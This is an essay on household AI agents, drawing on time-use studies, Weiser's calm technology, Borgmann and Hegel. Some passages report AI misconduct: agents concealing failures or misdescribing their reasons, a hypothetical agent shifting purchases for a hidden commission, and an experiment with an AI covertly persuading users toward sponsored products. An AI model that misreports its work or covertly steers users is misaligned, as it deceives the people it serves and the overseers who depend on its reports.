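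### Does AI shorten the working day?

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on AI and free time. It uses a national survey in which Americans account for one day in fifteen-minute steps, with about 124,000 respondents between 2004 and 2023, and ranks occupations by how closely their tasks resembled what AI could do. ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the working week of people three-quarters of the way up such a ranking grew by 3.75 hours, and their leisure shrank by 3.85 hours, relative to people a quarter of the way up.

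It is hard to believe that ChatGPT had an effect of four hours a week in its first year, when only a third of organisations had adopted generative AI, according to one survey that Jiang and colleagues cite. Other things were also changing in the same office jobs, such as employers' rules about working from home. Jiang and colleagues' estimate for the whole period, which allows for fixed differences between occupations, is more believable. It links the same step up the ranking to about 1.15 more hours of work a week. But they did not observe who used AI, so a translator who never used it counts as exposed if translators' tasks resemble what AI can do.

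Their evidence on causes is stronger, because the effect differs between workers in ways that a general trend towards longer hours would not explain. After 2020, employees in jobs that could be done from home worked about 2.2 hours a week longer if AI was well suited to monitoring them. Self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them, showed no such increase. Where employers had trouble keeping skilled staff, AI that made workers more productive lengthened the week by 2.9 hours less than elsewhere, a difference about the size of the average increase. Pay also rose with exposure to AI, but workers rated their jobs slightly lower. The leisure they lost was mostly time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling, while their screen time hardly changed.

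He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The developers in the analysis went from 21 pull requests each per month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a 1.5-fold increase to the developers' own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest was also due to AI.

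These developers worked slightly more, although a developer who can do a month's work in two weeks could in principle take the other two off. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. These figures probably overstate any increase in hours, because they come from timestamps on code and reviews, and every extra pull request adds a timestamp. The study measures output and provides almost no evidence about leisure, but it gives no sign that the company returned any of the gain as time off.

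The extra code also had to be checked. Proposed code changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by letting AI review the code. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals without a comment. Parents whose agent sends them forty requests for approval a week may also end up leaving the checking to AI or approving requests without comment.

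Surveys of time saved can make AI look more liberating than this. Zhanna Hamilton's *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time* cites a 2025 report by the London School of Economics and the consultancy Protiviti that found an average saving of 7.5 hours a week per employee. That figure could be accurate even if the working day has grown longer, because it measures hours saved on particular tasks and not how workers then used them.

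### When a machine does the whole job

A washing machine does only one step of the laundry. Somebody still has to notice that the basket is full, load the machine, and hang up and iron the shirts, so a family that wants clean shirts every day needs someone to spend more time on laundry. If a system did every step, including the noticing, the family could change shirts twice a day without anyone doing more work. Cowan's explanation would then be much weaker, but it still applies to an agent that only arranges things. If booking a swimming class takes no effort, the children may end up with three, and a parent will spend Saturday driving them there.

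The history of paid work may be an even worse guide. In nearly all of these studies, employers still wanted more human labour, so people could sell the hours that machines saved them. If AI can do the paid jobs too, employers will have no use for those hours, and people may get far more free time than Keynes expected, with or without an income. In 1930, Keynes saw "technological unemployment" as a passing phase. He was right for most of the following century because people kept finding work that machines could not do, so that record is weak evidence about a machine that could do that work too.

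Until then, the safest lesson is that better machines don't shorten the working week by themselves. Teenagers got time away from work through schools, old people through pensions, and workers got much of theirs through unions and laws. A country that adopts AI and leaves each worker to negotiate hours alone with an employer should expect something like the software company's result.

The historical evidence is less useful on dependence. When a washing machine broke down, the family could wash clothes in the bath, and the manufacturer could not switch the machine off remotely. Electricity is a closer parallel, because few households can make their own and the supplier can cut them off. But Dinkelman, and Rathi and Vermaak, studied jobs, pay and hours, not what happened to people who had disputes with the power company. A century of time diaries helps show what people do with the hours they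 save, but not whether a family could manage without its AI agent, replace it or influence its owner.

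## Does technology that needs no attention free its users or hide what controls them?

A washing machine needs somebody to load it and notice when it breaks, but the household's AI agent needs so little that after four years the family hardly thinks about it. Designers call technology seamless when it works without showing its parts or needing attention. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) gave the best-known argument that such technology frees people. Shortly before his death in 1999, Weiser and two colleagues admitted that it could also leave people unable to tell what was controlling their surroundings.

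### Tools that disappear

Weiser argues that the most profound technologies "are those that disappear". His first example is writing. Scribes once had to know as much about making ink or baking clay as about writing, whereas people now read street signs and sweet wrappers without deciding to. His second example is the electric motor. Around 1900, a typical factory had one engine, which drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Once motors were small and cheap, engineers could give every machine its own, and later put many into a single machine. Weiser counted 22 motors and 25 solenoids (coils that move a part when current flows) in the manual of an ordinary car. He wrote that a driver who paid close attention might notice each motor starting, "but there would be no point to it".

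Weiser thought tools disappear because of how people learn. Once people know something well enough, they stop being aware of it, and only then can they use it without thinking and turn to new goals. *The World is Not a Desktop* (Weiser, 1993) gives the example of a blind man tapping his cane, who feels the street rather than the cane. The freedom Weiser had in mind is self-direction, since people can focus on their aims when their tools don't need attention.

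Gehlen made a similar argument about habit. The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead had made it before either of them, in a 1911 introduction to mathematics that *Shelves of Technical Books* quotes. Good notation, Whitehead wrote, relieves the brain of unnecessary work and "sets it free to concentrate on more advanced problems". He thought civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. He compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which needs fresh horses and should be saved for the decisive moment.

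Whitehead was writing about operations that people still perform themselves. A schoolgirl who carries the one without thinking can stop and work out why it gives the right answer, but the family can't do the same with a tariff that the agent picked. His remark supports having fewer things to think about, but it doesn't show that people can safely lose the means of thinking about them.

Weiser didn't want people to lose those means either. *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (Weiser and Brown, 1996) describes technology that moves between the centre and the periphery of attention. A driver attends to the road and her passenger, not to the engine, but she notices at once if the engine makes an odd noise, so she must have been hearing the engine all along. The periphery lets people keep track of far more than they could attend to directly. Weiser and Brown write that when we bring something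 from the periphery to the centre, "we take control of it".

Their favourite example was the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. She hung eight feet of plastic cord from a small motor in a hallway ceiling and wired the motor to a network cable, so every passing bit of data made the cord twitch. People in nearby offices could hear it whirl when the network was busy and otherwise forget about it.

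By this standard, an agent that never shows the family anything isn't calm technology. They can't hear a tariff going wrong the way the driver hears her engine. Weiser and Brown also insist that the individual, not the environment, must be in charge of moving things between the periphery and the centre. *Reflective Computing* (2026) objects that in practice the system decides what reaches the periphery and when, and that calm technology "reduces demand but does not invite thought". This criticism is fair for a designed display such as the string, but less so for engine noise, which nobody selected for the driver's benefit.

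### The butler

In the 1990s, the main rival to Weiser's vision was the computer as a servant. Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues in *Less Is More* that the best model for dealing with a computer is "a well-trained English butler" who answers the phone, recognises callers, interrupts only when appropriate and may even tell a white lie for an employer. Weiser and Negroponte debated the idea at MIT in front of 700 people, while an actor dressed as a butler introduced them and made snide remarks. In *Open House*, Weiser (1996) recalled that the butler was fun up to a point, but also distracting and intrusive.

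One of Weiser's objections was that a computer people have to talk to and give orders to is "too much the center of attention", since it takes time to keep even two people working together smoothly. A set of slides, Weiser (1992), *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, adds an objection about who has the skill, using the example of a pilot who needs help to avoid collisions. An agent would act as a co-pilot and call out "collision, collision, go right and down". Weiser preferred a cockpit that kept the pilot aware of the surrounding airspace all the time, so that she would no more fly into another aircraft than walk into a wall. She would then keep the skill herself instead of following an instruction that she may not understand. Weiser also warned in the slides that the agent appeals to an old fantasy of "the perfect, all-powerful, slave".

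The slides have gained new readers since companies began selling AI agents. In *Eyeballs, not assistants*, Sloan (2025) writes that one page of them describes the world more accurately than all the sales pitches for agents combined.

An agent that keeps asking the family to approve payments is the kind of butler Weiser disliked. But his complaint about attention no longer applies once the agent has learned their habits and stopped asking. Weiser anticipated this objection, listing among the problems with his own position that "a good butler is also invisible" and that people want a butler, not just a better life. He conceded that agents suit some jobs, such as filtering information, and even hoped for an "anticipatory computer, that needs no commands", which is a fair description of the family's agent.

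His objection about skill still applies, however quiet the agent becomes. A driver loses nothing by ignoring a wiper motor, because it only turns when she moves a switch. The family's agent decides which engineer to hire and which tariff to accept. It also holds their passwords, payment cards and calendar in one place. The slides list a "single locus of information about me" as a mark of the agent model, whereas Weiser wanted information to be partial and scattered among many devices. A silent AI manager is therefore worse than either a butler or a wiper motor, because it makes choices as a butler does but is as easy to forget as the motor, so the family is less likely to question them.

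### "Hard to know what is controlling what"

In 1991, Weiser warned that hundreds of invisible computers in every room, all sensing people and linked by fast networks, could make past totalitarianism look like "sheerest anarchy". He feared that marketing firms, as well as governments, might misuse them. He hoped encryption would protect private data. He also liked the computer scientist Jim Morris's rule that computers should be as safe as the physical world but no safer. A burglar can break through a locked door but leaves traces, so an intruder in a computer should have to leave traces too.

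These remedies protect against outsiders, whereas the family gave the household's provider their data and asked it to act for them. Encrypting the connection between the house and the provider would keep a thief from reading the grocery order but would not limit what the provider could do with it.

PARC's researchers learned more about this by using their own inventions, including badges that tracked people around the building. *The origins of ubiquitous computing research at PARC in the late 1980s*, a 1999 essay by Weiser, Gold and Brown, describes an unexpected problem that newspapers reported as "Big Brother Comes to the Office". People usually discussed it as a privacy problem, but the three men thought it "is really one of control". When a system is both invisible and extensive, they wrote, it becomes "hard to know what is controlling what". People also can't tell where information is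 going, what will happen if they merely walk into a room, or whether something is broken or is working correctly but unhelpfully. The three men wrote that how to keep such a system both simple and under control was a major open question.

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, found the same problem in ordinary homes. They interviewed 23 people in 19 American households with a Nest, a thermostat that builds a heating schedule from how people adjust the temperature. Most were satisfied with it overall, mainly because they could read its display and control it from their phones, but they had more trouble with its learning. One man turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was visiting, and the thermostat treated this as a new routine. Six months earlier he had said it worked well, but now he was thinking of removing it. Users generally struggled to tell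 what the thermostat had learned, and some couldn't tell whether it was saving them energy, although many had bought it for that.

Most of these people were well off and good with technology, and many wrote software for a living. If they couldn't work out what one thermostat was doing, an ordinary family is unlikely to do better with an agent that also runs the bills, food and repairs.

### Showing the seams

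In 2003, University of Glasgow computer scientists Chalmers and MacColl questioned whether invisible technology had to be seamless. In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, they note that companies and research programmes had turned Weiser's idea of "invisible" technology into a demand for parts that fit together without visible joints, though Weiser himself had called seamlessness misleading and favoured "beautiful seams". Chalmers and MacColl proposed "seamful" design, in which people can ignore a system's joints most of the time but find and use them when they want to.

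One of their examples is the mobile phone. Its bars show signal strength, so a caller whose line is breaking up knows to walk to the window. As she travels, the network also passes her call from one mast's area, or cell, to the next. The phone doesn't show this handover, and few callers would want it to. Some phones could display the current cell for users who wanted it, and one of the two researchers kept this switched on because moving to another cell can bring a better signal.

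People can also use a technology's faults to their advantage. In a game in the streets of Sheffield, three runners chased online players around a shared map. Satellite positioning misplaced the runners by about 12 metres on average, and sometimes by more than 100. They caught few players on the first day, but by the second they had learned where the positioning worked well and waited there in ambush. A map that hid these errors would have taken away their best tactic.

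Chalmers and MacColl don't claim "that seamlessness is always bad, or that seamfulness is always good". According to *PatchLens* (2026), the researchers Inman and Ribes go further and reject the idea that the two kinds of design are rivals. No system reveals everything, so a designer has to choose which parts to show, and the choice depends on what the user is meant to do with what she sees. For a household, this suggests showing a seam when somebody in the family could act on it. If they see the price of heating at six in the evening, they can run the heat pump at another time, but they can't act on the route the agent's messages take to the power company.

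### One household, two managers

Suppose the agent makes 200 choices a month. In January the children's grandmother stays for ten days, and their father turns the heating up from 20 to 23 degrees. The agent treats this as the new routine, which adds $50 a month to the bill. In February a supermarket starts paying the agent's provider a commission, and the agent moves the weekly order there, where the same food costs $6 a week more.

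A silent manager doesn't tell the family about either change. The house feels stuffy, so somebody opens a window. The coffee tastes different, but the family can't tell whether the usual brand sold out, became more expensive, or was replaced by one that pays for placement. By the end of April they have overspent by about $150 on heating and $70 on groceries. They have spent no time on either, and they would say the agent works perfectly.

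A manager could show its choices through a lamp and a monthly page. The small lamp, beside the thermostat, turns amber when the heating uses much more than it did in similar weather last year. The father sees it the day after his mother leaves and taps a button to say that the extra heat was only for her visit. The monthly page leaves out routine purchases and lists what has changed. It shows that the groceries now come from another shop, cost $6 a week more, and that the shop pays the provider. It also has a button to switch back. All this takes about ten minutes a month.

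The silent manager can still be the better deal. If the family value their time at $20 an hour, ten minutes of attention a month costs them $40 a year, so a silent agent would save them money if its hidden mistakes cost less than that. But this calculation treats the losses as accidents, whereas the provider accepted the commission deliberately and could accept more if it knew nobody was looking.

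Showing users more isn't always better. If the agent asked for approval of all 200 choices, at 20 seconds each, the family would spend over an hour a month on it and might catch fewer errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence of "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve one step after another stop checking each one closely. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which applies Weiser and Brown's ideas to AI agents, describes the same dilemma. An agent that asks about every ambiguity hands the work back to its user, and one that acts on its own assumptions may do something the user didn't want. The paper's prototype shrinks each task to a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds and comes back when the user points at it. This is a design proposal, and it doesn't settle which questions an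 agent should ask.

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) recommends showing users milestones and collapsing routine actions. It also found agents that got stuck without detecting it or presented imperfect drafts as finished, so milestones should include what the agent failed to do as well as what it did. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that as agents gain autonomy, people may get control back only after the agent has done something that matters. A monthly summary is soon enough for groceries, because the family can change shops the next week. It would be too late for a two-year energy contract, so the agent should ask before signing one.

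People seem willing to supervise an agent in this way, at least for a while. In *Tariff Agent*, Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2015) gave ten people in Britain an agent that could choose their electricity tariff each day. The tariffs were simulated, but each person had a £30 budget and kept whatever was left after 14 days. They could have the agent only suggest a tariff, let it switch by itself, or choose a setting in between, and they could change the setting at any time. The agent made mistakes, partly because it assumed that tomorrow's consumption would equal today's. In this trial and a longer one that followed, most users kept checking on the agent and took responsibility when its choices turned out badly. Their continued involvement is encouraging, though a provider might benefit when customers blame themselves for its agent's errors. Two weeks is also a short time, and Alan and colleagues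 cite a follow-up study of the Nest thermostat in which people interacted with it less over time and missed chances to save energy.

Steering is harder to notice than error because nothing looks broken. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book by using a search engine or talking to an AI model. They secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

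| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

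The labels and the warning doubled people's accuracy, but the fall in sponsored choices was too small to rule out chance. This suggests that disclosure alone may not protect people. The monthly page might do better than a label, because it names the cheaper shop and arrives when nobody is trying to sell the family anything, but Salvi and colleagues didn't test one. Their results also understate what a silent manager could do, because an agent that does the shopping doesn't have to persuade anyone. The AI in the experiment had to talk people into a sponsored book, and it succeeded less often when it had to hide its aim.

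Shops may also steer an agent without its provider intending it. In tests of AI shopping agents, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page and an "Overall Pick" tag both strongly affected what the agents bought. A "Sponsored" tag made them less likely to buy, which suggests that agents may resist labelled advertising better than the readers in the book experiment did. But these biases differed between models and changed when a company upgraded its model. A family could not discover them from its own shopping, because it never sees what the agent would have bought if the shop had listed its products in a different order. Researchers could find them because they set up that comparison. Some seams are useful only to people who can test an agent many times, so showing them to each household would achieve little.

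A provider may have reasons to keep all of this out of sight. *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026) found that people were less inclined to keep using a device once they saw that it did not handle their data as they had trusted it to. Companies that want to sell AI as a utility, like water or electricity, have a further reason to make it something people use without noticing. The philosopher Albert Borgmann has a separate objection to hidden machinery, which applies even when the provider is honest.

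Even a manager that shows its choices writes its own account of them. Mitchell and colleagues cite cases in which agents gave misleading accounts of their reasons or produced reports that concealed failures. The Dangling String avoided this problem because Jeremijenko wired it to the cable, so it moved with the traffic itself rather than with a summary of it. The family already have two similar checks, an electricity meter and a bank statement, provided that the statement still comes to them and not only to the agent.

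## Is something lost when goods arrive without effort?

Suppose the provider is honest, a monthly page lists every change the agent makes, and the family could switch to a rival tomorrow. Nobody deceives or dominates the family, and it never runs short of anything. Some philosophers think it could still be worse off than a family that has to work for what it needs. Their objection concerns self-direction more than interference. People discover many of their aims by doing things, and somebody who has never cooked or mended anything has fewer aims to choose from.

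### The stove and the thermostat

The best-known version of this objection comes from the philosopher Albert Borgmann. *The Difference Between Things and Devices* (Borgmann 1984) starts from the promise that technology will free people from toil and enrich their lives, but Borgmann thought it usually frees them in a way that leaves their lives poorer.

His argument depends on what he calls availability. A good is available if people can have it instantly, everywhere, safely and easily. Warmth in Montana a hundred years earlier met none of these conditions. Somebody had to fell, saw, split, haul and stack the wood, and then light the fire, before anyone was warm. Some rooms had no heat, people could burn themselves or set the house on fire, and the fire needed constant attention.

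In Borgmann's sense, a device consists of a commodity, which is the good it makes available, and the machinery that produces it. Central heating provides warmth, and few people care whether the boiler burns coal or gas. Engineers can replace the machinery completely without confusing users, as they did when quartz watches succeeded spring-driven ones. They also tend to hide it, because machinery in plain view requires skill and attention, and people buy devices to avoid needing either.

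Borgmann contrasts devices with "things", which are inseparable from their surroundings and from the work of using them. One such thing was a family's wood stove, for which the mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood. The cold stove marked the start of the morning, and the family gathered around it to work and rest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, he called such objects focal things, after the Latin word for hearth, and the activities around them focal practices. His other examples include running, making music and "the culture of the table", which means preparing a meal and eating it together.

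Borgmann writes that central heating "procures mere warmth and disburdens us of all other elements". The family no longer has to chop wood, but chopping it also taught a skill, gave the children a job that mattered and tied the household to the seasons. Gehlen expected relief from small tasks to free people for higher ones. Borgmann worries that some of the higher tasks were part of the small ones, so people lost both.

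Borgmann argues that the family has lost more than knowledge, so a course in engineering would not restore what is missing. Even a father who understood his heat pump perfectly would have only theoretical knowledge of it, since he could hardly repair or shape it, and he would learn nothing from it about the people who made it. Borgmann contrasts this with the workshop of George Sturt, an English wheelwright who described his trade in 1923. Sturt's men fitted each wagon to the soil of a particular farm, the slope of its hills and the temper of its owner, often to a sixteenth of an inch. Borgmann was already writing in 1984 that "friendly" computers show how wide the gap has grown between a function anyone can use and machinery almost nobody understands.

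He did not want to abolish devices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as the effort of cooking for friends. He thought technology had mostly removed bad burdens between about 1850 and 1950, with triumphs such as clean water, and had since turned to frivolous ones, with products such as flavoured water in plastic bottles.

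By this standard, most of what the family's agent does is harmless. Handling the electricity bill never brought a household together, and comparing tariffs is a chore that exists only because of earlier devices. Borgmann's objection becomes serious when the agent takes over cooking, gardening, writing to friends and putting the children to bed.

### Who carried the wood

Borgmann concedes that people often found the stove's extra tasks burdensome, but he says less about how unevenly the burden fell. In his own description the mother builds the fire, so she has to get up in a freezing house. A man could remember the hearth fondly because he spent more time sitting beside it than cleaning it. Cowan found that when gas and piped water arrived, husbands and sons were freed from their share of the work, but wives still had to do theirs.

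Sturt's evidence has a similar weakness, because he owned the workshop in which he reports "kindly feeling" between employer and men. He also admits that workmen later earned more than he had once made in profit. He believed no wage could replace the physical satisfaction they used to get from working with timber and iron. He may have been right, but Borgmann is relying on an employer's account of how his workmen felt.

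The stove also gathered the family partly because the other rooms were cold. A daughter who wanted to read alone had to sit in the cold to do it. Central heating made her freer in Berlin's sense by giving her another option, and if she comes down to dinner now, it is because she wants to. Borgmann could answer that she comes down less often, but some of the closeness he admired depended on people having no other warm room to go to.

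Verbeek (2002) argues in *Devices of Engagement* that Borgmann conflates two meanings of "engagement": exertion, the effort people had to make to get what they needed, and absorption in something worth doing for its own sake. Fetching wood was exertion, since people did it to keep warm and would gladly have got warm some other way. A car cannot replace going for a run, because people don't go running to get somewhere. Devices therefore remove exertion directly, but they threaten absorption only if people grow so used to consuming that they give up such activities.

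Verbeek adds that devices can make people more engaged. A student in a shared house can practise on an electronic piano with headphones when an acoustic one would be impossible. Even the microwave gave some cooks more to do, because they began to prepare separate portions, one with extra pepper and another without salt.

In *Response to My Readers* (2002), Borgmann accepted most of this. He had praised good running shoes himself, and held that devices can support engagement but cannot supply it. But he argued that a few good examples don't show how people typically use devices. If a Dutch visitor complained that Americans give too little foreign aid, he wrote, showing the visitor the cancelled cheques of three generous friends would not answer the complaint.

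That is a fair reply, but Borgmann also needs evidence of typical use. He cited research that linked watching television to low mood and something like addiction. He had conceded that the data did not show general happiness falling as living standards rose, only that further gains added less and less happiness, and eventually none. He thought newer studies might support a stronger claim. We would expect diminishing returns if devices crowd out better things, but also if people get used to comfort.

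### When the agent can do the next thing too

Verbeek's defence of devices is strongest when each device does one job. A boiler only provides heat, so a family that no longer chopped wood still had to find other things to do and do them themselves. An AI agent that orders the groceries can also take over those activities, such as planning the garden, writing to the grandmother and composing a birthday song.

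Hildebrand, in *Preserving Meaning in an Age of Algorithms and AI*, argues that generative AI turns inquiry into a commodity. Someone who asks for an essay outline gets one without the search that would have produced it. Hildebrand grants that technology has replaced much harmful labour, and he does not object to calculators. He worries that people will lose the habit of finding things out, especially with others, because an inquiry often changes what the inquirer is looking for. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes a similar change in writing. Typing was already partly like using a device, but it still demanded something of the writer, and AI completes the change by removing that demand.

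How much a machine disengages people also depends on how they approach it. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations*, which applies Borgmann's ideas to AI agents, gives the example of a mechanic who restores old cars. When he drives one, he enjoys the result of his own work, while most drivers experience only the speed. A racing driver falls between them, since he may be extraordinarily skilled but not know how the engine works. The parents could approach their agent a little like the mechanic approaches his cars, by asking it to teach them how to bleed a radiator instead of sending for someone.

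Strictly speaking, general-purpose AI does not remove the option of staying engaged. The father can still bake bread, but he has less reason to when better bread arrives by itself, and he has to decide against the easier course every time. Some options also depend on what other people choose. The mother can go on singing whatever her neighbours do, but she cannot sing a piece in eight parts if the rest of the choir stays at home. She loses that option even though nobody has interfered with her and each absent singer made a reasonable choice.

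Brian Boyd wrote most of The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He asks when people care only about an outcome and when the way they reach it also matters. He argues that using AI seems worth it at any given moment, because people are busy and tired and it works, and that they notice what they have given up only when they look back on many such moments. One of his examples is a working mother who clones her voice to read to her children while she answers email, so they get the story without her company.

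Boyd also recounts the experience of the writer Meghan O'Rourke. Chronic illness had left her short of energy and concentration, and at first ChatGPT gave her back a sense of agency. But as it got better at imitating her style, she began to feel that her own writing was the imitation.

Boyd's best evidence against his own worry is the experience of Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame. With delivery robots, she no longer had to rely on somebody's kindness for every snack, and she still went out to eat with friends. ChatGPT wrote practice problems in a format her screen reader could read, which helped her succeed in required science and mathematics courses. Boyd regrets a society in which people need less kindness from one another, but admits that it would seem churlish to deny her these tools. The independent living movement would defend them more strongly,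 because she now decides for herself when she eats.

In The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist who commented on a draft of Boyd's essay, describes the danger as people becoming "less independent and less capable of interdependence". Neither happened to Simon. AI took over tasks that had kept her from other activities, but it took over the activity O'Rourke cared about. When a household decides what to delegate, whether its members care about an activity is a better guide than the number of tasks they hand over.

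People could also let AI choose what they care about. An agent that picks the children's hobbies as well as booking the lessons would be a small step in that direction. *AI and the machinization of humans* (2026) argues that AI relieves people of "the burden of self-determination", much as religion once did by telling them what a human being is. It also argues that people should not want this relief.

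### The lord who only consumes

Nearly two centuries before Borgmann, G. W. F. Hegel described a person who suffers from being served. His account of lordship and bondage in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807) starts from the claim that a being exists as self-conscious only if another self-conscious being acknowledges it. Two people meet, and each wants this acknowledgement without giving it in return. They fight, and each risks death to prove that he values something above survival. One comes to fear death and submits. The winner becomes the lord and the loser his bondsman. Hegel's word for the loser is *Knecht*, which Ethical Politics' *Remarks on Master Servant* translates as "servant" because it can cover feudal bondage but not slavery.

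The lord now places the bondsman between himself and the world. The bondsman struggles to grow and bake the food that the lord eats. But the lord's victory disappoints him, because the acknowledgement he fought for comes from someone whose opinion he does not respect. He also knows things only by using them up, so his satisfaction ends with the meal, and he needs the bondsman to provide the next one.

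In Hegel's account of the lord and bondsman, the bondsman cannot consume what he makes. He has to hold back his desire and shape material that resists him. The table he builds remains when the work is done, and he sees his own ability in it. This is how he comes to understand himself as more than someone else's instrument, while the lord learns nothing comparable. Hegel thought that without the fear of death and the discipline of service, the work would have given the bondsman only a knack for making particular things.

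Green's "enslaved masters" are in much the same position as this lord. The parents in the household give orders and the dinners come, but they recognise nothing of themselves in the result. In one respect they are further from the work than any lord. Borgmann observes that a feudal lord and lady always had to reckon with their servants' moods, frailty and insubordination. The family's agent has neither moods nor frailties, so the parents never have to notice what their comfort requires.

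But the comparison fails at its starting point, because the agent did not fight the parents for acknowledgement and give in for fear of death. Nor do the parents look to it for respect, which they can get from friends, colleagues and each other. The lord's first disappointment therefore arises only if people treat the machine as a companion. The New Atlantis retells a conversation between Celeste, a twice-divorced woman of 66, and her son about her "boyfriend", a ChatGPT character. She likes that she can turn him off when she does not want to deal with him. Hegel would say that affection from someone she can switch off cannot give her the acknowledgement she wants. Celeste says she is happy, and Hegel's theory does not show that she is wrong.

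Hegel's lord has no occupation except being served, but a mother who has her groceries delivered can still struggle with a difficult alto part and hear herself improve. If people understand themselves by shaping something that resists them, they need some activity that lets them do this, but it doesn't have to be shopping. The argument is therefore an objection to delegating everything, but only a very weak one to delegating a great deal.

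The bondsman's half of the story applies even less well to AI. Hegel's bondsman comes to understand himself through work, and nobody has shown that an AI agent gains anything similar from tasks such as ordering milk. If anyone gains strength from this service, it is more likely to be the provider, which learns how the household runs while the family forgets.

### Gardens, boats and games

People can keep a skill after they no longer need it. Millions grow vegetables they could buy more cheaply, and others sail across the sea when they could fly. The New Atlantis mentions orienteers, who cross forests with a map and compass, and the Polynesian Voyaging Society, whose sailors still navigate the Pacific by the sun and stars.

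But few people do these things, and a skill that everyone once had can become a pastime for those with money and free weekends. Borgmann's critics made the same complaint about focal practices, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One of them, Michael Power, thought only the "heroic or saintly" could live as Borgmann recommended. AI could partly solve this problem. If it gave a cleaner with two jobs as much free time as a professor has, without reducing her income, she could take up sailing too.

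In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher asks whether activities like these could fill a whole life. Danaher thinks paid work is bad for most people and hopes machines will take it over, but he worries that if machines also make the discoveries and solve the social problems, human effort will no longer contribute to knowledge or to other people's welfare. People could merge with machines to stay useful, or they could stop competing with them and devote themselves to games and other pursuits with low stakes. Danaher prefers the second course, which he calls the virtual utopia, a term that also covers ordinary games such as chess played in person.

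Danaher borrows his idea of games from Bernard Suits, whose dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that make the task harder because she wants to play by them. Danaher argues that games, unlike idleness, let people develop skill, show courage or fairness, and make friends.

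In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines technology so advanced that even leisure loses its practical point. Someone who jogs to stay healthy could take a drug with the same effect, and someone who enjoys shopping for clothes would know that an AI could choose better ones. Bostrom thinks much would remain, including pleasure, rich experience and activities people value for themselves. People could set themselves artificial purposes, as they do when they play games. They could also have purposes that arise from their ties to others, for example if a tradition requires a particular person to carry it on.

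### Is chosen effort worth as much?

Imagine two fathers who split the same amount of wood each winter. One has only a stove for heat, while the other has a heat pump that never fails but likes a fire. They use the same skill and get equally tired, so their work would have the same worth if skill and exertion were all that mattered.

On a wet morning when neither father feels like going out, the first goes anyway because his children will be cold if he doesn't, and the second stays in bed. People relied less on willpower when they had no choice. MacLean, in *Not Letting AI Master Us*, makes a similar point about thinking. He writes that "the sheer need to mentally organize things" and to focus patiently had diminished before AI arrived, and that AI now also saves people the time it takes to produce their own thoughts. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who spends some of the time he saves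 reading Trollope, but most people probably need more of a push than Cowen does. Borgmann hoped people would cultivate fortitude, by which he meant the strength to resist what is easy.

They can also arrange things so that they need less of it. The second father could promise an elderly neighbour a load of logs every Saturday. A sailor chooses to leave the harbour, but ten miles out she has to deal with the wind whether she feels like it or not. Borgmann's example is a jogger choosing between running in the mountains and using a perfect simulator. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thought the simulated run was worth less, even if it felt identical, because she could start and stop it on a whim. A reader can accept part of this without sharing his dislike of simulators. Joining a chess league, where opponents expect her on Thursday, gives a player more of the commitment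 that necessity once imposed than doing puzzles on her phone.

Such arrangements still leave something out, because the second father's children don't need him to keep them warm. Suits describes this problem in his Utopia, where a man who misses work takes up carpentry. Anyone there can have a house at once, so his building is really a game. The Grasshopper fears that if people like this man realised they were only playing, they would think their lives hardly worth living. This seems too gloomy as a prediction, since many pensioners enjoy growing tomatoes they know they could buy. But many pensioners also have grandchildren to look after, and can look back on decades when other people needed their work.

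The father could make his work necessary again by disconnecting the heat pump, but only by exposing his children to the cold, and they would be right not to thank him. Needed effort gets part of its worth from the harm it prevents, and nobody who can end that harm should let it continue so that people have something useful to do. Chosen effort is therefore worth less in one respect, but that is no reason to refuse the heat pump. It may be a reason to feel sorry for the first father when he gets one, if keeping his family warm was how he knew they relied on him.

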